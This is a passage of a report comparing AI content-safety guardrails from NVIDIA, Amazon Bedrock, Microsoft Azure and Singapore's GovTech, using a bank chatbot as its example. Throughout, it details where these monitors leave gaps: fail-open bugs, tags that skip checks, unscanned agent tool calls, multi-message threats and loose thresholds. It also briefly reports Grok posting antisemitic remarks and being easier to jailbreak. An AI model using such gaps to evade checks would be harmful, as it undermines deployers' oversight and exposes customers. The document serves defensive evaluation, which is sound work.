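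Statistical independence is harder to judge. NVIDIA trained these guards with LoRA, which learns a comparatively small adjustment to a model's existing weights, so a guard inherits most of what its base model learned. If the bank's chatbot also runs on Gemma, it and its Nemotron 3.5 guard have closely related origins, and if one misreads an obscure slang term or coded phrase, the other may well misread it too. A chatbot on Claude or GPT-5.5 shares no declared ancestor with the guard. A guard can also pick up errors from its training labels. If Qwen tends to label some kind of fraud harmless, a guard trained on Qwen's labels may do the same, whatever its base model.

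These are only reasons for suspicion. The model card for Nemotron 3.5 gives scores on more than a dozen benchmarks, but none compares the guard's misses with those of the model behind it. For now, a deployer can at least read the model cards and avoid an obvious match between guard and chatbot, for instance by putting a Gemma-based guard around a Llama-based chatbot.

The newer guards fix the main defect of self-checks because a separate model applies a policy that the deployer has written. In NVIDIA's example, the standard policy would block a question about supplements for lowering cholesterol, but a custom policy that permits general health advice would allow it. The guard can also reason before it decides. In NVIDIA's tests, reasoning raised the score on tax policies from 0.86 to 0.89 but lowered it on general safety policies from 0.91 to 0.86, so the bank would have to test its own policy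 with and without reasoning.

The deployer should also check which languages the model supports. NVIDIA lists twelve for Nemotron 3.5, and Polish is not one of them. The older Llama-based version 3 officially supports nine, but NVIDIA reports that it generalises to others, including Polish.

### What the bank gains and what it takes on

NVIDIA publishes the toolkit's code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so when the chatbot refuses a customer, the bank's engineers can look up the exact prompt the guard sent to its model. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with the classifiers around Claude.

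A deployer can also keep the checking in-house. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* shows how to run the toolkit on the deployer's own cluster, with pattern-matching and a detector for sensitive data. However, rails that call outside vendors send them the customer's text. The library also has a usage-reporting feature, which a deployer can turn off with a setting, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0. If the chatbot itself runs on another company's model, that company still receives whatever passes the input rails.

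The bank decides whether a rail runs. Neither NVIDIA nor the model's developer can disable a rail or stop the bank from deleting one. Some small settings also determine whether a check is enforced. For example, the F5 rail lets the deployer choose whether the toolkit blocks a message or lets it through unchecked when F5's service returns an error.

The deployer also has to keep the toolkit up to date. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list fixes for cases in which the software reported success without a valid check. IORails passed a message when it could not interpret a safety model's output, and it also returned a pass when the requested checks could not run on the supplied messages. A bank on an older version still has these faults, and they would not show in its logs. Upgrading takes work too, because the same release removed a parameter that custom checks may use and renamed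 actions for three vendors' rails. The next patch, 0.24.1, included a fix that let the toolkit interpret the output of NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5 guard.

Rebedea and colleagues found that a reply using dialog rails took about three times as long as an unguarded one and cost about three times as much, because the dialog process made three model calls in sequence. Those figures describe the 2023 software and are a poor guide to a current installation that runs only input and output checks. The library can now combine the three steps in one call, though NVIDIA warns that quality may suffer. A dedicated guard is an additional model, which adds to hardware costs. NVIDIA tested the four-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 on its H100, A100 and RTX PRO 6000 processors, which a large bank may already own and a small one would probably rent.

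## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: a filtering service separate from the model

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that companies use to call language models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other developers. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails as a separate filtering service. A bank that uses NVIDIA's toolkit runs the checking software itself, whereas a bank that uses Amazon's service fills in a configuration, which Amazon calls a guardrail, and Amazon's computers check the text. The bank has nothing to install, but it can't inspect or retrain the classifiers because it never gets a copy of them.

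### Six safeguards

A guardrail can combine any of the six kinds of check in AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

| Safeguard | What the bank supplies | How the service decides |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | A strength for each of six categories of harm | Learned classifiers |
| Denied topics | A short description of each topic | Probably a learned model |
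| Word filters | A list of words and phrases | Exact match |
| Sensitive information filters | Types of personal data, or patterns | Probabilistic detection for types, fixed rules for patterns |
| Contextual grounding checks | Source text and minimum scores | Scores for the reply, probably from a learned model |
| Automated Reasoning checks | A document that Bedrock turns into rules | Formal logic |

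Amazon does not explain how the service matches a message to a denied topic. But the service has to judge meaning, because the bank supplies only a plain-language description and customers can ask which fund to buy in thousands of ways. Word filters are much more predictable and suit a list of competitors' names, but they miss misspellings.

Detecting personal data requires both estimation and exact matching. Names and addresses have no fixed form, so the service estimates whether a piece of text is a name or address. The bank's account numbers follow a set format, which an engineer can describe exactly with a regular expression, a pattern such as "two letters followed by eight digits". In both cases the bank chooses whether to block the message or mask the data.

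Grounding checks are for chatbots that answer from documents. Suppose a customer asks about foreign transfers and the chatbot says they are free, but the bank's fee schedule lists a charge. The reply should get a low grounding score because it contradicts the source. A correct statement about mortgages would get a low relevance score because it doesn't answer the customer's question. The guardrail intervenes when either score is below the bank's threshold.

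Unlike the rest of Guardrails, Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon added in August 2025, compare the chatbot's answers with logical rules. The bank uploads a document such as its overdraft rules, Bedrock converts it into logical rules, and the bank's staff test and correct them. If the rules bar anyone under 18 from an overdraft and the chatbot offers one to a 17-year-old customer, the check can find the contradiction and identify the rule that the offer breaks.

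AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls the resulting answers "provably truthful", but the proof is only relative to the rules. If Bedrock converted a clause of the document incorrectly, or the document is out of date, a false answer can pass. Errors can also enter when the reply is translated from ordinary English into logical statements, before the logic is applied.

None of the six checks covers the model's reasoning, only its answer. NVIDIA's toolkit has the same gap.

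### One request through ApplyGuardrail

If the chatbot's model runs on Bedrock, the bank can name a guardrail in each call to the model. Bedrock then checks the input and the reply, and returns the bank's refusal message if it finds a violation. The bank can also use a separate call, ApplyGuardrail, to check text without running a foundation model. The text can come from any source, including chatbots that run on OpenAI's models or Google's Gemini outside Amazon's cloud. A bank could therefore change its model supplier and keep its guardrail. If the new supplier ran the model outside Amazon's cloud, the bank would be sending its customers' messages to both companies.

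Suppose the bank's guardrail has these settings:

- a denied topic named "Fiduciary Advice", with a refusal message
- content filters at medium strength
- a list of banned words
- masking for names and card numbers

A customer asks how to invest for her retirement so that she has $5,000 a month. The bank's application sends the guardrail's identifier and version number, the question, and the label `INPUT`, which marks the text as coming from a user. (For a model's reply the label would be `OUTPUT`.)

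AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows the response to a question almost identical to this one. The `action` field is `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, the output is the preset refusal, "I apologize, but I am not able to provide fiduciary advice", and an assessment names the denied topic that the question matched. The usage record lists one unit each for topics, content, words and sensitive information, so all four checks ran, though only the topic check found a match.

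If she had only given her name, the service would have returned her message with `{NAME}` in its place. If she had done both, the application would have received only the refusal. For a harmless message, the action is `NONE` and the output is empty, meaning the application should continue with the original text.

ApplyGuardrail returns a verdict, and the bank's own code has to act on it. If an engineer forgets to handle the `action` field, the bank pays for a check that blocks nothing. The response also reports how many of the total characters the guardrail checked, which helps the bank audit its setup. The bank can also request most of the results that did not trigger a block, which is an easy way to find near misses before customers do.

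### What Amazon fixes and what the bank sets

Amazon defined the six harm categories. Hate, for instance, covers text that insults or dehumanises people because of an identity such as race, religion or disability, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The bank can't edit this definition, but it can write a denied topic to stop abuse of its branch staff that fits none of the categories.

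Amazon also builds the classifiers and decides when to change them. In November 2025 it upgraded the content filters, prompt-attack detection and denied topics in the service's Standard tier to handle computer code better. Customers did not have to change their existing configurations, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A guardrail's results can therefore change even when the bank has changed nothing. The bank can freeze its settings by saving a numbered version of its guardrail that nobody can edit, but Amazon does not promise that this also freezes the classifiers.

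The bank can choose between the older Classic tier of filters and the newer Standard tier. Classic supports English, French and Spanish, while Standard supported up to 60 languages at its launch, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). A bank with Polish customers would therefore need Standard, and would still have to test it in Polish. Standard also allows 1,000 characters to define a denied topic, compared with 200 in Classic.

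One reason to delay moving to Standard, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, is that a bank may have tuned its grounding thresholds on Classic and not yet retested them. The same threshold can produce different results once Amazon's scoring changes.

The bank chooses the rest: the topics, words and patterns, the strengths and thresholds, whether to block or mask, and the wording of the refusal. In June 2026 Amazon gave deployers more of the decision with a call named InvokeGuardrailChecks. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), the call returns numerical scores for severity and confidence and never blocks text itself. The application decides whether to block, retry, log or let the text through. The call supports content filters and the detection of prompt attacks and personal data. Denied topics are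 not on that list, so the bank would still need an ordinary guardrail for its ban on investment advice.

### What a weak setting lets through

For each category, a content filter reports how confident it is that the text is harmful: none, low, medium or high. The bank sets the filter's strength on a scale with the same four names, which is confusing because the two scales run in opposite directions. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the rule:

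| Filter strength | Confidence levels it blocks | Confidence levels it allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All |
| Low | High | None, low, medium |
| Medium | High, medium | None, low |
| High | High, medium, low | None |

If someone tells the chatbot that he knows what time the cashiers leave work, and the violence filter flags the message with medium confidence, the guardrail blocks it at medium strength but passes it to the model at low strength. The confidence levels measure how likely the text is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be, so a carefully worded serious threat may get a lower level than a crude joke.

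The console defaults to medium for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks, according to Turbot's *Policy*, the documentation for a third-party tool that manages cloud settings. A bank that accepts these defaults therefore lets through any content the harm filters flag with low confidence.

A bank may have good reasons to lower the setting further. AWS acknowledges that the safety mechanisms around models can block legitimate work, such as police analysts reading threats or health workers writing up a crisis. The bank's fraud team has the same problem when it pastes in a scammer's messages. Amazon can't tell from the setting whether the bank lowered it for the fraud team or because customers were complaining, and the service doesn't require the bank to explain.

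### Making a guardrail compulsory

Amazon does not require a guardrail by default, so a developer at the bank can call a model on Bedrock without one. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a rule called *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* that treats this as a security fault and flags any permission that allows it.

Administrators can close the gap in two ways. The first, available since March 2025, is to add a condition to the bank's access permissions that names a guardrail. Bedrock then rejects any call that doesn't specify that guardrail, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025). Each application still has to name the guardrail, but one that omits it gets an error instead of an unguarded answer.

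The other way, which came out of preview in April 2026, applies the guardrail automatically. Large companies usually split their use of Amazon's cloud into many accounts, one for each team or product, under a central management account. The bank's security team creates a guardrail in the management account, saves a numbered version, gives the other accounts permission to use it, and attaches a policy to the whole organisation or to some of its accounts. Bedrock then applies the guardrail to every call the policy covers. If the chatbot team also has its own guardrail, both apply and the stricter setting takes effect, so the team can add restrictions but can't remove the security team's.

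An administrator's settings can still let text through unchecked. Applications can put tags around part of a prompt so that a guardrail checks only that part, which saves money when the rest is the bank's own text. A careless team could use the tags to skip text that needs checking. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) therefore advises administrators to set `input_tags` to `ignore`, but the sample policy beside that advice sets it to `honor`. A bank that copied the sample would still let its teams skip checks this way.

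The bank also needs a guardrail in each Amazon region where it wants enforcement. Administrators can exempt particular models. Automated Reasoning checks don't work in compulsory guardrails, and including one causes failures.

AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a wrong guardrail identifier in the policy makes every Bedrock call across the target organisation fail. Customers would get no answers, guarded or unguarded, until someone fixed it. However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* lists "non-enforcement of safeguards" among the results of the same mistake, which suggests that unguarded answers could get through.

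This gives the bank's security team authority over its chatbot team, a modest form of institutional independence within one company. The people under pressure to launch the product can't switch off the filter, though a boss over both teams can tell the security team to detach the policy. Amazon's policy also covers only calls made through Bedrock. If the chatbot team calls OpenAI directly, only the bank's own code can ensure that ApplyGuardrail runs.

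### Checks on what an agent does

Amazon has since extended compulsory checks from text to actions. AgentCore is its service for running AI agents, programs in which a model calls tools to carry out a task. AgentCore Policy controls which actions an agent may take, and since June 2026 it can run Guardrails on a tool's inputs and outputs, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The check runs outside the agent's code, so it still applies to transfers even if a customer persuades the bank's agent to ignore its instructions.

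In December Amazon opened this checkpoint to other guard vendors. IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a company announcement, describes how the security firm Check Point examines an action for prompt attacks, leaks of sensitive data or harmful content and sends its results to AgentCore Policy. AgentCore then compares the results with the policy the bank wrote and allows or denies the action.

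This is probably the most useful feature in the product for a bank that worries about relying on Amazon's classifiers alone, because the bank can add a second check without building a second enforcement system. The checks apply to selected actions, so even though Check Point says that agents cannot bypass the controls, the bank has to select the right actions and make sure its agents have no other route to the payment system.

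On November 29 Amazon announced a preview of checks that use a conversation's history to catch attacks spread over several messages, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. The application supplies its instructions and the earlier messages, and the service selects the relevant parts. One check covers an agent's tool calls, and the application can stop a flagged call, ask the user to confirm it, or just log it. Only approved customers can use the preview, and the announcement gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

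### Amazon's own monitoring

Amazon doesn't require a guardrail, but it runs some checks that the bank can't configure. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may look for use that breaks its own terms or those of the model's developer. Amazon also scans for images of child sexual abuse, and it may block the request and report it to the authorities. If a customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer Amazon's questions, Amazon can suspend the customer's access.

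For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. Customers in a special programme are exempt from this retention until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic. It does not share the stored text with either developer. Amazon therefore does some of the monitoring on Bedrock that a developer does for its direct customers. This separates the monitor from the model's developer, although Amazon earns money from the same traffic and has invested in some of the developers whose models it hosts.

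Amazon's documentation is inconsistent on human review, because another version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the process as fully automated. Amazon's monitoring does not replace the bank's guardrail, since Amazon makes its customers responsible for inputs and outputs, and a user who asks the chatbot for a share tip breaks only the bank's rule.

### Amazon's figures and what is behind them

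Amazon advertises that Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. Anirban Ghoshal reported that the figure was 85% when the service left preview in 2024. Amazon presents the current figure without naming the test set, languages, filter strength or tier. Even if the figure is accurate, at least 12 of every 100 harmful items get through, and the number could be much higher because 88% is a maximum.

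It also gives no false-alarm rate alongside the 88%. A filter could block 88% of harmful messages but also half of the harmless ones, which would make it unsuitable for a bank. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reported the figure as "88% accuracy", but accuracy also counts harmless messages that are correctly let through. For example, if 10 messages in 1,000 are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 99% accurate.

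The same caution applies to Amazon's claim that Automated Reasoning identifies correct model responses with "up to 99% accuracy". The product description again does not explain how Amazon tested this, and it does not give the share of wrong answers that the check approves, which is the figure a bank would care about most. Outside researchers have tested the content filters, and their results are a better guide than Amazon's claims.

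Amazon discloses much less about its classifiers than NVIDIA does about its guard models. A general AWS statement on its generative AI services says they are trained and tested on thousands to trillions of data points, depending on the service, which is too wide a range to be useful here. Amazon does not appear to have published the base model, the training data or the source of the labels for Guardrails. A bank therefore can't check, as it can with a Nemotron guard, whether the filter comes from the same model family as its chatbot.

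The bank can measure the overlap, though, because ApplyGuardrail works without a model. It can collect a few hundred messages that its policy forbids, send each one separately to the guardrail and to the unguarded chatbot, and count how many get past both.

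## Microsoft's filters around models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

Amazon lets a bank decide whether a model gets a guardrail. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that depends on which company made the model. OpenAI's models come with Microsoft's filter switched on, and customers need Microsoft's approval to switch it off. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes with the same filter, but Microsoft warns that the filter probably won't be enough. Anthropic's Claude seems to come without Microsoft's filter, and Anthropic runs its own safeguards there.

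Customers get models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic through Microsoft Foundry, Azure's platform for building products on AI models. A guardrail in Foundry is a named set of checks that the customer attaches to a model or an agent. Microsoft runs these checks with classifiers from Azure AI Content Safety, its filtering service. Customers can also call that service separately, much as they can call Amazon's ApplyGuardrail. Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* presents these controls under a newer name.

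### Four categories and a confusing scale

The filter covers four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category the classifiers grade a message or reply as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft defines these grades by how severe the content is, whereas Amazon's levels reflect the classifier's confidence.

The customer sets a threshold for each category, and the filter flags everything at or above it.

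| Threshold | Severities it flags | Severities it lets pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium, high | Safe |
| Medium | Medium, high | Safe, low |
| High | High | Safe, low, medium |

Microsoft sets the default at medium for text, in both prompts and replies. The default is low, which is stricter, for models that generate images.

"High" is the strictest filter setting on Amazon's scale but the loosest one short of "off" on Microsoft's, so a bank that moves from Amazon to Microsoft could easily choose the wrong setting. Microsoft's documentation also labels the high threshold "most restrictive" right after explaining that it flags only the most severe content. An engineer who trusted that label would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

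The default also lets through some messages that a bank would want to know about. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm text comes from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. If a customer in debt wrote something similar to the bank's chatbot, the filter would pass her message to the model. Passing it on is probably right, because a stock refusal would be a terrible answer. But medium severity includes wishes and fantasies about suicide, so slightly different wording could get her message blocked.

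Annotation helps with such cases. A check on a model can either annotate, reporting what it found while letting the text through, or annotate and block. The report gives the category and severity, and Microsoft can return it even for severities the customer has not set to block. The bank's code could then show a helpline number next to the chatbot's reply. For agents, Foundry offers only the option to annotate and block.

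When the filter blocks, the application gets an error that describes the rule, as Microsoft shows with sample code. The bank decides what its customer sees instead of a reply.

### The other detectors

Three further detectors are on by default for text models. One looks for prompts that try to override the model's instructions. The other two look for protected text and for code from public repositories in the model's replies. The bank can add others:

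- a detector for indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads
- a detector for personal data, which can also redact it
- a groundedness check, similar to Amazon's grounding check
- lists of banned words

A ban on investment advice fits none of the standard categories, so the bank would have to build that rule itself.

In the usual chat format, Foundry's input check looks for the four harms only in the customer's latest message. Someone who spreads a threat over several messages may therefore get each piece past the input check, though the output check could still catch a harmful reply. Foundry checks for indirect attacks only in the parts of a prompt that the bank's engineers have marked as documents, so it doesn't check an unmarked email for them.

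Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the service can work in many other languages but accuracy may vary, so the bank would again have to run its own tests in Polish. Microsoft describes the classifiers only as neural networks that sort text into several classes, so the bank would learn as little about their lineage as it does about that of Amazon's classifiers.

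Each checkpoint adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. A customer would hardly notice the delay with a chatbot that checks one message and one reply. An agent that makes twenty tool calls, with a check before and after each, could spend two to four seconds on the checks.

### OpenAI's models: a filter the bank can't remove by itself

Every model that Microsoft sells directly starts with a standard guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2, except audio models such as OpenAI's Whisper. Customers can't edit this guardrail, but they can replace it with their own. They can change the thresholds for the four harms in their own guardrail but can't delete those checks.

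According to Microsoft, all customers may adjust the filters' thresholds, but they need approval to turn the guardrail partly or fully off. Only customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme can apply. The same restriction covers Microsoft's separate abuse monitoring, and some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning that off.

The route was even narrower in December 2025, when Microsoft accepted applications only from "managed customers" and said that nobody could become one at the time. A start-up without an account team therefore had no way to apply.

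This restricts the bank more than a filter it chose for itself would. A bank that runs NeMo Guardrails can delete a rail, and a bank on Bedrock can detach its own compulsory guardrail, because the bank made the rule. On Azure, the rule comes from Microsoft, which supplies the model. Suppose the bank's chatbot launches tomorrow and the violence filter keeps blocking customers who write that a fee is "killing" them. The manager can raise the threshold herself, but to remove the check she has to ask Microsoft, which isn't working to her deadline.

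Microsoft has a financial interest in who gets approved, though, because it earns money from the bank's traffic and owns a stake in OpenAI. Most customers who can apply are large enough to have an account team, and these are the customers Microsoft would least like to lose. There is still a decent argument for the rule, because an account team knows who the customer is and can ask what it wants to do with an unfiltered model. That is hard with someone who signed up with a credit card. But a crisis charity that needs to discuss suicide frankly may have a better case than a large retailer and still not be eligible.

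### How much the rule guarantees

A bank can't remove the whole filter, but it can set all four thresholds to high without needing approval, so that the filter blocks only what Microsoft grades as most severe.

The high threshold still covers the worst self-harm cases, because Microsoft grades suicide instructions as high. But it grades text that explains how to attack a person as medium, and its example is advice on killing a stranger without being caught. For violence, it reserves the high grade for content such as extremist propaganda, recruitment and attack planning. A bank using the high threshold would therefore let the advice on killing a stranger through, unless the model itself refused to write it.

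Agents create further gaps in coverage. If the bank attaches a guardrail to an agent on Foundry, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. A security team therefore can't rely on a strict threshold it sets on the model, because the team that builds the agent may attach a looser guardrail. With Bedrock's compulsory guardrails, by contrast, the stricter setting applies when two apply. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence check on the user's input and the final answer but none on its tool calls, so Foundry doesn't scan what the agent sends to its tools or gets back from them.

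An application can also override the deployment's guardrail for a single call to the model by naming a different one. The other guardrail must already exist, so the bank can limit the damage by controlling who may create guardrails.

Microsoft applies no default content safety guardrail to agents that customers write themselves and host on Foundry. If an agent's definition leaves out one optional setting, its own prompts and responses would go unchecked, although the model it calls may still have a filter. Omitting the setting requires no approval, so an engineer who doesn't know about it could leave the guardrail off by accident.

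Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of the portal, describes a toggle that turns filtering off for a single model endpoint. The toggle applies to serverless deployments, and the instructions don't mention approval. Microsoft is replacing that portal, which may close this gap.

A bank that objects to the rule can also use OpenAI's models through Amazon, which doesn't require a guardrail. Microsoft's rule therefore applies to OpenAI's models only on Azure, though changing clouds to avoid one filter is a lot of trouble.

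### Grok: on sale with a warning

On July 8, 2025, the version of Grok that posts on the social network X praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and attributed the posts to a change in code upstream of the language model. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. Microsoft tested it over the summer and offered it to a restricted group of customers before releasing it more widely in September.

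If xAI's explanation is right, a bank that calls Grok through Azure would not necessarily have the same fault, because it would use its own instructions and code. But Microsoft still got poor results when it tested the model it was going to sell. It reported in its Azure model card, *Grok 4* (2025), that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. It found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It also warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models.

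Microsoft gave later versions of Grok the same assessment in stronger words. *grok-4-20-reasoning* covers a version that is now generally available, and *grok-4.3* covers a newer one that was still in preview in September 2026.

| Model | Microsoft's overall finding | Use of Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | "Less aligned" than other models it sells directly | Customers "should" use it |
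| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | "Less safe" than those models | Microsoft requires it |
| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe" than those models | Microsoft requires it |

Microsoft found higher risks in both newer versions of hateful, sexual and violent content, content that glorifies self-harm, and successful jailbreaks. It publishes the scores in a separate benchmark tab and a chart. In the text of the cards, Microsoft gives no numbers and describes Grok's jailbreak success rates only as "significantly higher" than those of other models.

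Microsoft requires both the filter and a "system safety message", which contains instructions to the model about what to avoid. The filter is easy to enforce because it is on by default and customers need approval to remove it. The safety message depends on the customer, who could write one vague sentence and claim to have complied.

Microsoft expects that the two together "will probably not mitigate all the risks", because Grok may produce kinds of harm that Azure AI Content Safety doesn't cover. It tells customers to run their own tests and add their own protections before they put Grok into production. Vendors don't often write this about a product they sell. The warning shifts part of the work, and perhaps part of the blame, to the bank.

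The same filter gives less protection around a weaker model for a second reason. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and the filter misses one harmful reply in ten. If the model produces 20 harmful replies, 2 reach the attacker. If a weaker model produces 200, 20 reach the attacker, ten times as many even though the filter is equally good. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio would also depend on whether Grok's harmful replies are easier or harder to recognise than those of other models.

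Microsoft writes in the cards that xAI seeks to reduce its models' risks by evaluating their behaviour and adding safeguards, and that the details are in xAI's own model cards. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's finding, because a developer can do both and still produce a model that is easier to jailbreak than its rivals.

This is the clearest case so far of a platform judging a model independently of its developer. Microsoft ran its own tests, reached an unflattering conclusion and published it on the page where customers buy the model. Microsoft has mixed motives, because it profits from Grok's sales but also from the success of OpenAI, one of xAI's main competitors. Customers can still use the published benchmarks to compare the models without relying on Microsoft's descriptions.

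Despite the finding, Microsoft made Grok 4.20 generally available with the warning still attached. It could have kept the model in preview until the results improved, but chose to sell it with a compulsory filter.

### Claude: Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft classes Claude as a "Non-Microsoft Product", which customers buy through Azure's marketplace. When Claude became generally available on Azure, Microsoft said that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, meaning the company that handles customers' prompts and Claude's replies. Microsoft is the processor for serverless models that Azure hosts itself.

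Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about whether its filter applies to Claude. According to the page on default settings, they apply to all models except audio ones. But in May 2026 Microsoft told customers using Claude to set up content safety themselves, because Foundry had no built-in filtering for Claude at deployment. Although that instruction predates the general release, two other documents support it. The overview of guardrails limits them to models "sold by Azure", which Claude is not, and Microsoft's template for deploying a model with a content filter accepts models from nine companies, including OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic. A bank that deploys Claude on Azure therefore probably gets no Microsoft filter unless it adds one.

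A deployer using Claude can add a filter from a company that neither built Claude nor runs it by having its own code send each message and reply to Azure AI Content Safety. But the deployer could remove those calls at any time, so the rule that makes the filter binding for OpenAI's models wouldn't protect anyone here.

A bank that builds an agent on Claude in Foundry can attach a guardrail to the agent. If it doesn't, the agent inherits any guardrail attached to its model, and Claude presumably has none. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Microsoft advertised its guardrails as an addition to the model's built-in safeguards, and a hurried buyer could easily assume the guardrails were already running.

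### When Anthropic's safeguards act on Azure

Anthropic's classifiers stay in place when a customer buys Claude from Microsoft's catalogue, so they can block a request to Claude Fable 5 on Azure. The customer pays nothing for blocked input.

Microsoft's filter returns an error when it blocks a request, while a refused request to Fable 5 returns a successful response that contains a refusal marker instead of an answer. A bank that wrote its code for OpenAI's models on Azure may check only for errors. If it then switched to Fable 5, its chatbot could show customers an empty reply.

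Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Foundry doesn't support automatically switching to another Claude model after a block. The bank's own application has to detect the refusal and send the request to a second model. A block that would lead to a slightly weaker answer on a platform with automatic switching can therefore appear as a flat refusal on Foundry.

Customers can choose between two places for Claude to run. Under one option the computers belong to Azure, and under the other they are Anthropic's own, but Anthropic operates the service in both cases. All versions of Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's computers. The choice affects where the data goes:

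- When Claude runs on Azure, the content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays there, and Anthropic can review it.
- The classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure, without the prompts or replies.

The first point may be recent. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that data could leave Azure when Anthropic's safeguards flagged it for review, even under the Azure option. It also quoted a Reddit user whose client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how they handle data.

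A developer's safeguard can therefore drive away customers for reasons unrelated to false alarms. Anthropic needs access to flagged content to review it, and a bank with strict rules on customer data may not be able to grant that access. With OpenAI's models and Grok, the bank has to trust Microsoft, which it already has a contract with for everything else on Azure. Microsoft does offer a version of Claude with no data retention for sensitive work, though not necessarily for every model.

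### Google's extra check on Claude

According to Ansari's account, Claude on Google's cloud comes with the platform's own check for child sexual abuse images, though this is not an established fact.

If it is right, Google checks only input images, for a single kind of harm, and leaves the rest to Anthropic. That filter is much narrower than the one Microsoft puts around OpenAI's models, but neither Anthropic nor the bank chose it. Microsoft refers customers to Anthropic's documentation for how Claude's traffic on Azure is screened for harmful content.

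### What Microsoft can decide against the developer

| | OpenAI's models | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Microsoft's filter at the start | On | On, and Microsoft requires it | Most likely absent |
| Who can allow its removal | Microsoft | Microsoft | The bank, if it added the filter |
| Who decides which customers get access | Microsoft | Microsoft | Anthropic, for the Mythos models |

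Microsoft can block replies from OpenAI's models and Grok that their developers would have allowed. It wrote the categories and runs the classifiers, and neither OpenAI nor xAI has a part in the approval process. If xAI thought the filter blocked too many of Grok's replies, it could complain to Microsoft or stop selling through Azure, but it couldn't switch the filter off.

A filter can remove an answer but can't supply one that the model refuses to write. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse a legitimate question from the bank's fraud team, the model will still refuse it even if Microsoft approves switching off the filter.

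Microsoft has much less say over Claude. It can't admit a customer to the Mythos models, because Anthropic grants access at its sole discretion, even on Azure. Microsoft's approval process for guardrails also doesn't cover Anthropic's classifiers. Like any dissatisfied customer, though, Microsoft can limit its own use of the models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed a report in June that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's new data retention rules. Microsoft was offering the same model to its customers at the time.

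A bank that adds Microsoft's filter to Claude gets safeguards run by two independent companies, which is more institutional independence than the other two arrangements offer. It may still not get two chances to catch the same request, because Fable's classifiers and Microsoft's filter mostly check for different things. If a request for help breaking into a payment system gets past Anthropic's classifiers, Microsoft's filter has no harm category for it. Microsoft's filter, in turn, may be the only one of the two that checks for a customer's threat against a cashier.

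## A government's own filter: Singapore's LionGuard and Sentinel

Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, which earn money from the models they filter, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) sells no foundation model. It builds digital systems for public bodies, and it made its own filter, LionGuard, because it found that existing filters often misread the way Singaporeans write.

Many Singaporeans use Singlish, a creole that combines English with Chinese, Malay, Tamil and dialects such as Hokkien, often within one sentence. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of "chionging", which adds an English ending to a Chinese word for rushing. Some slurs are also local. "Ceca", originally the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, became a slur for Indian nationals. A filter not trained on that use might treat the word as a harmless acronym.

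### The first LionGuard

Foo and Khoo started with the harm categories in filters from OpenAI, Meta and Google's Jigsaw, and aligned them with Singapore's codes of practice for the internet. This produced seven categories: hateful, harassment, public harm, self-harm, sexual, toxic and violent.

They then collected about 8.9 million comments from Reddit and from HardwareZone, a local forum with a reputation for abuse. Most were harmless, so to get enough harmful ones, the researchers drew half of their 138,000 texts from threads that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words, and the other half at random from the rest.

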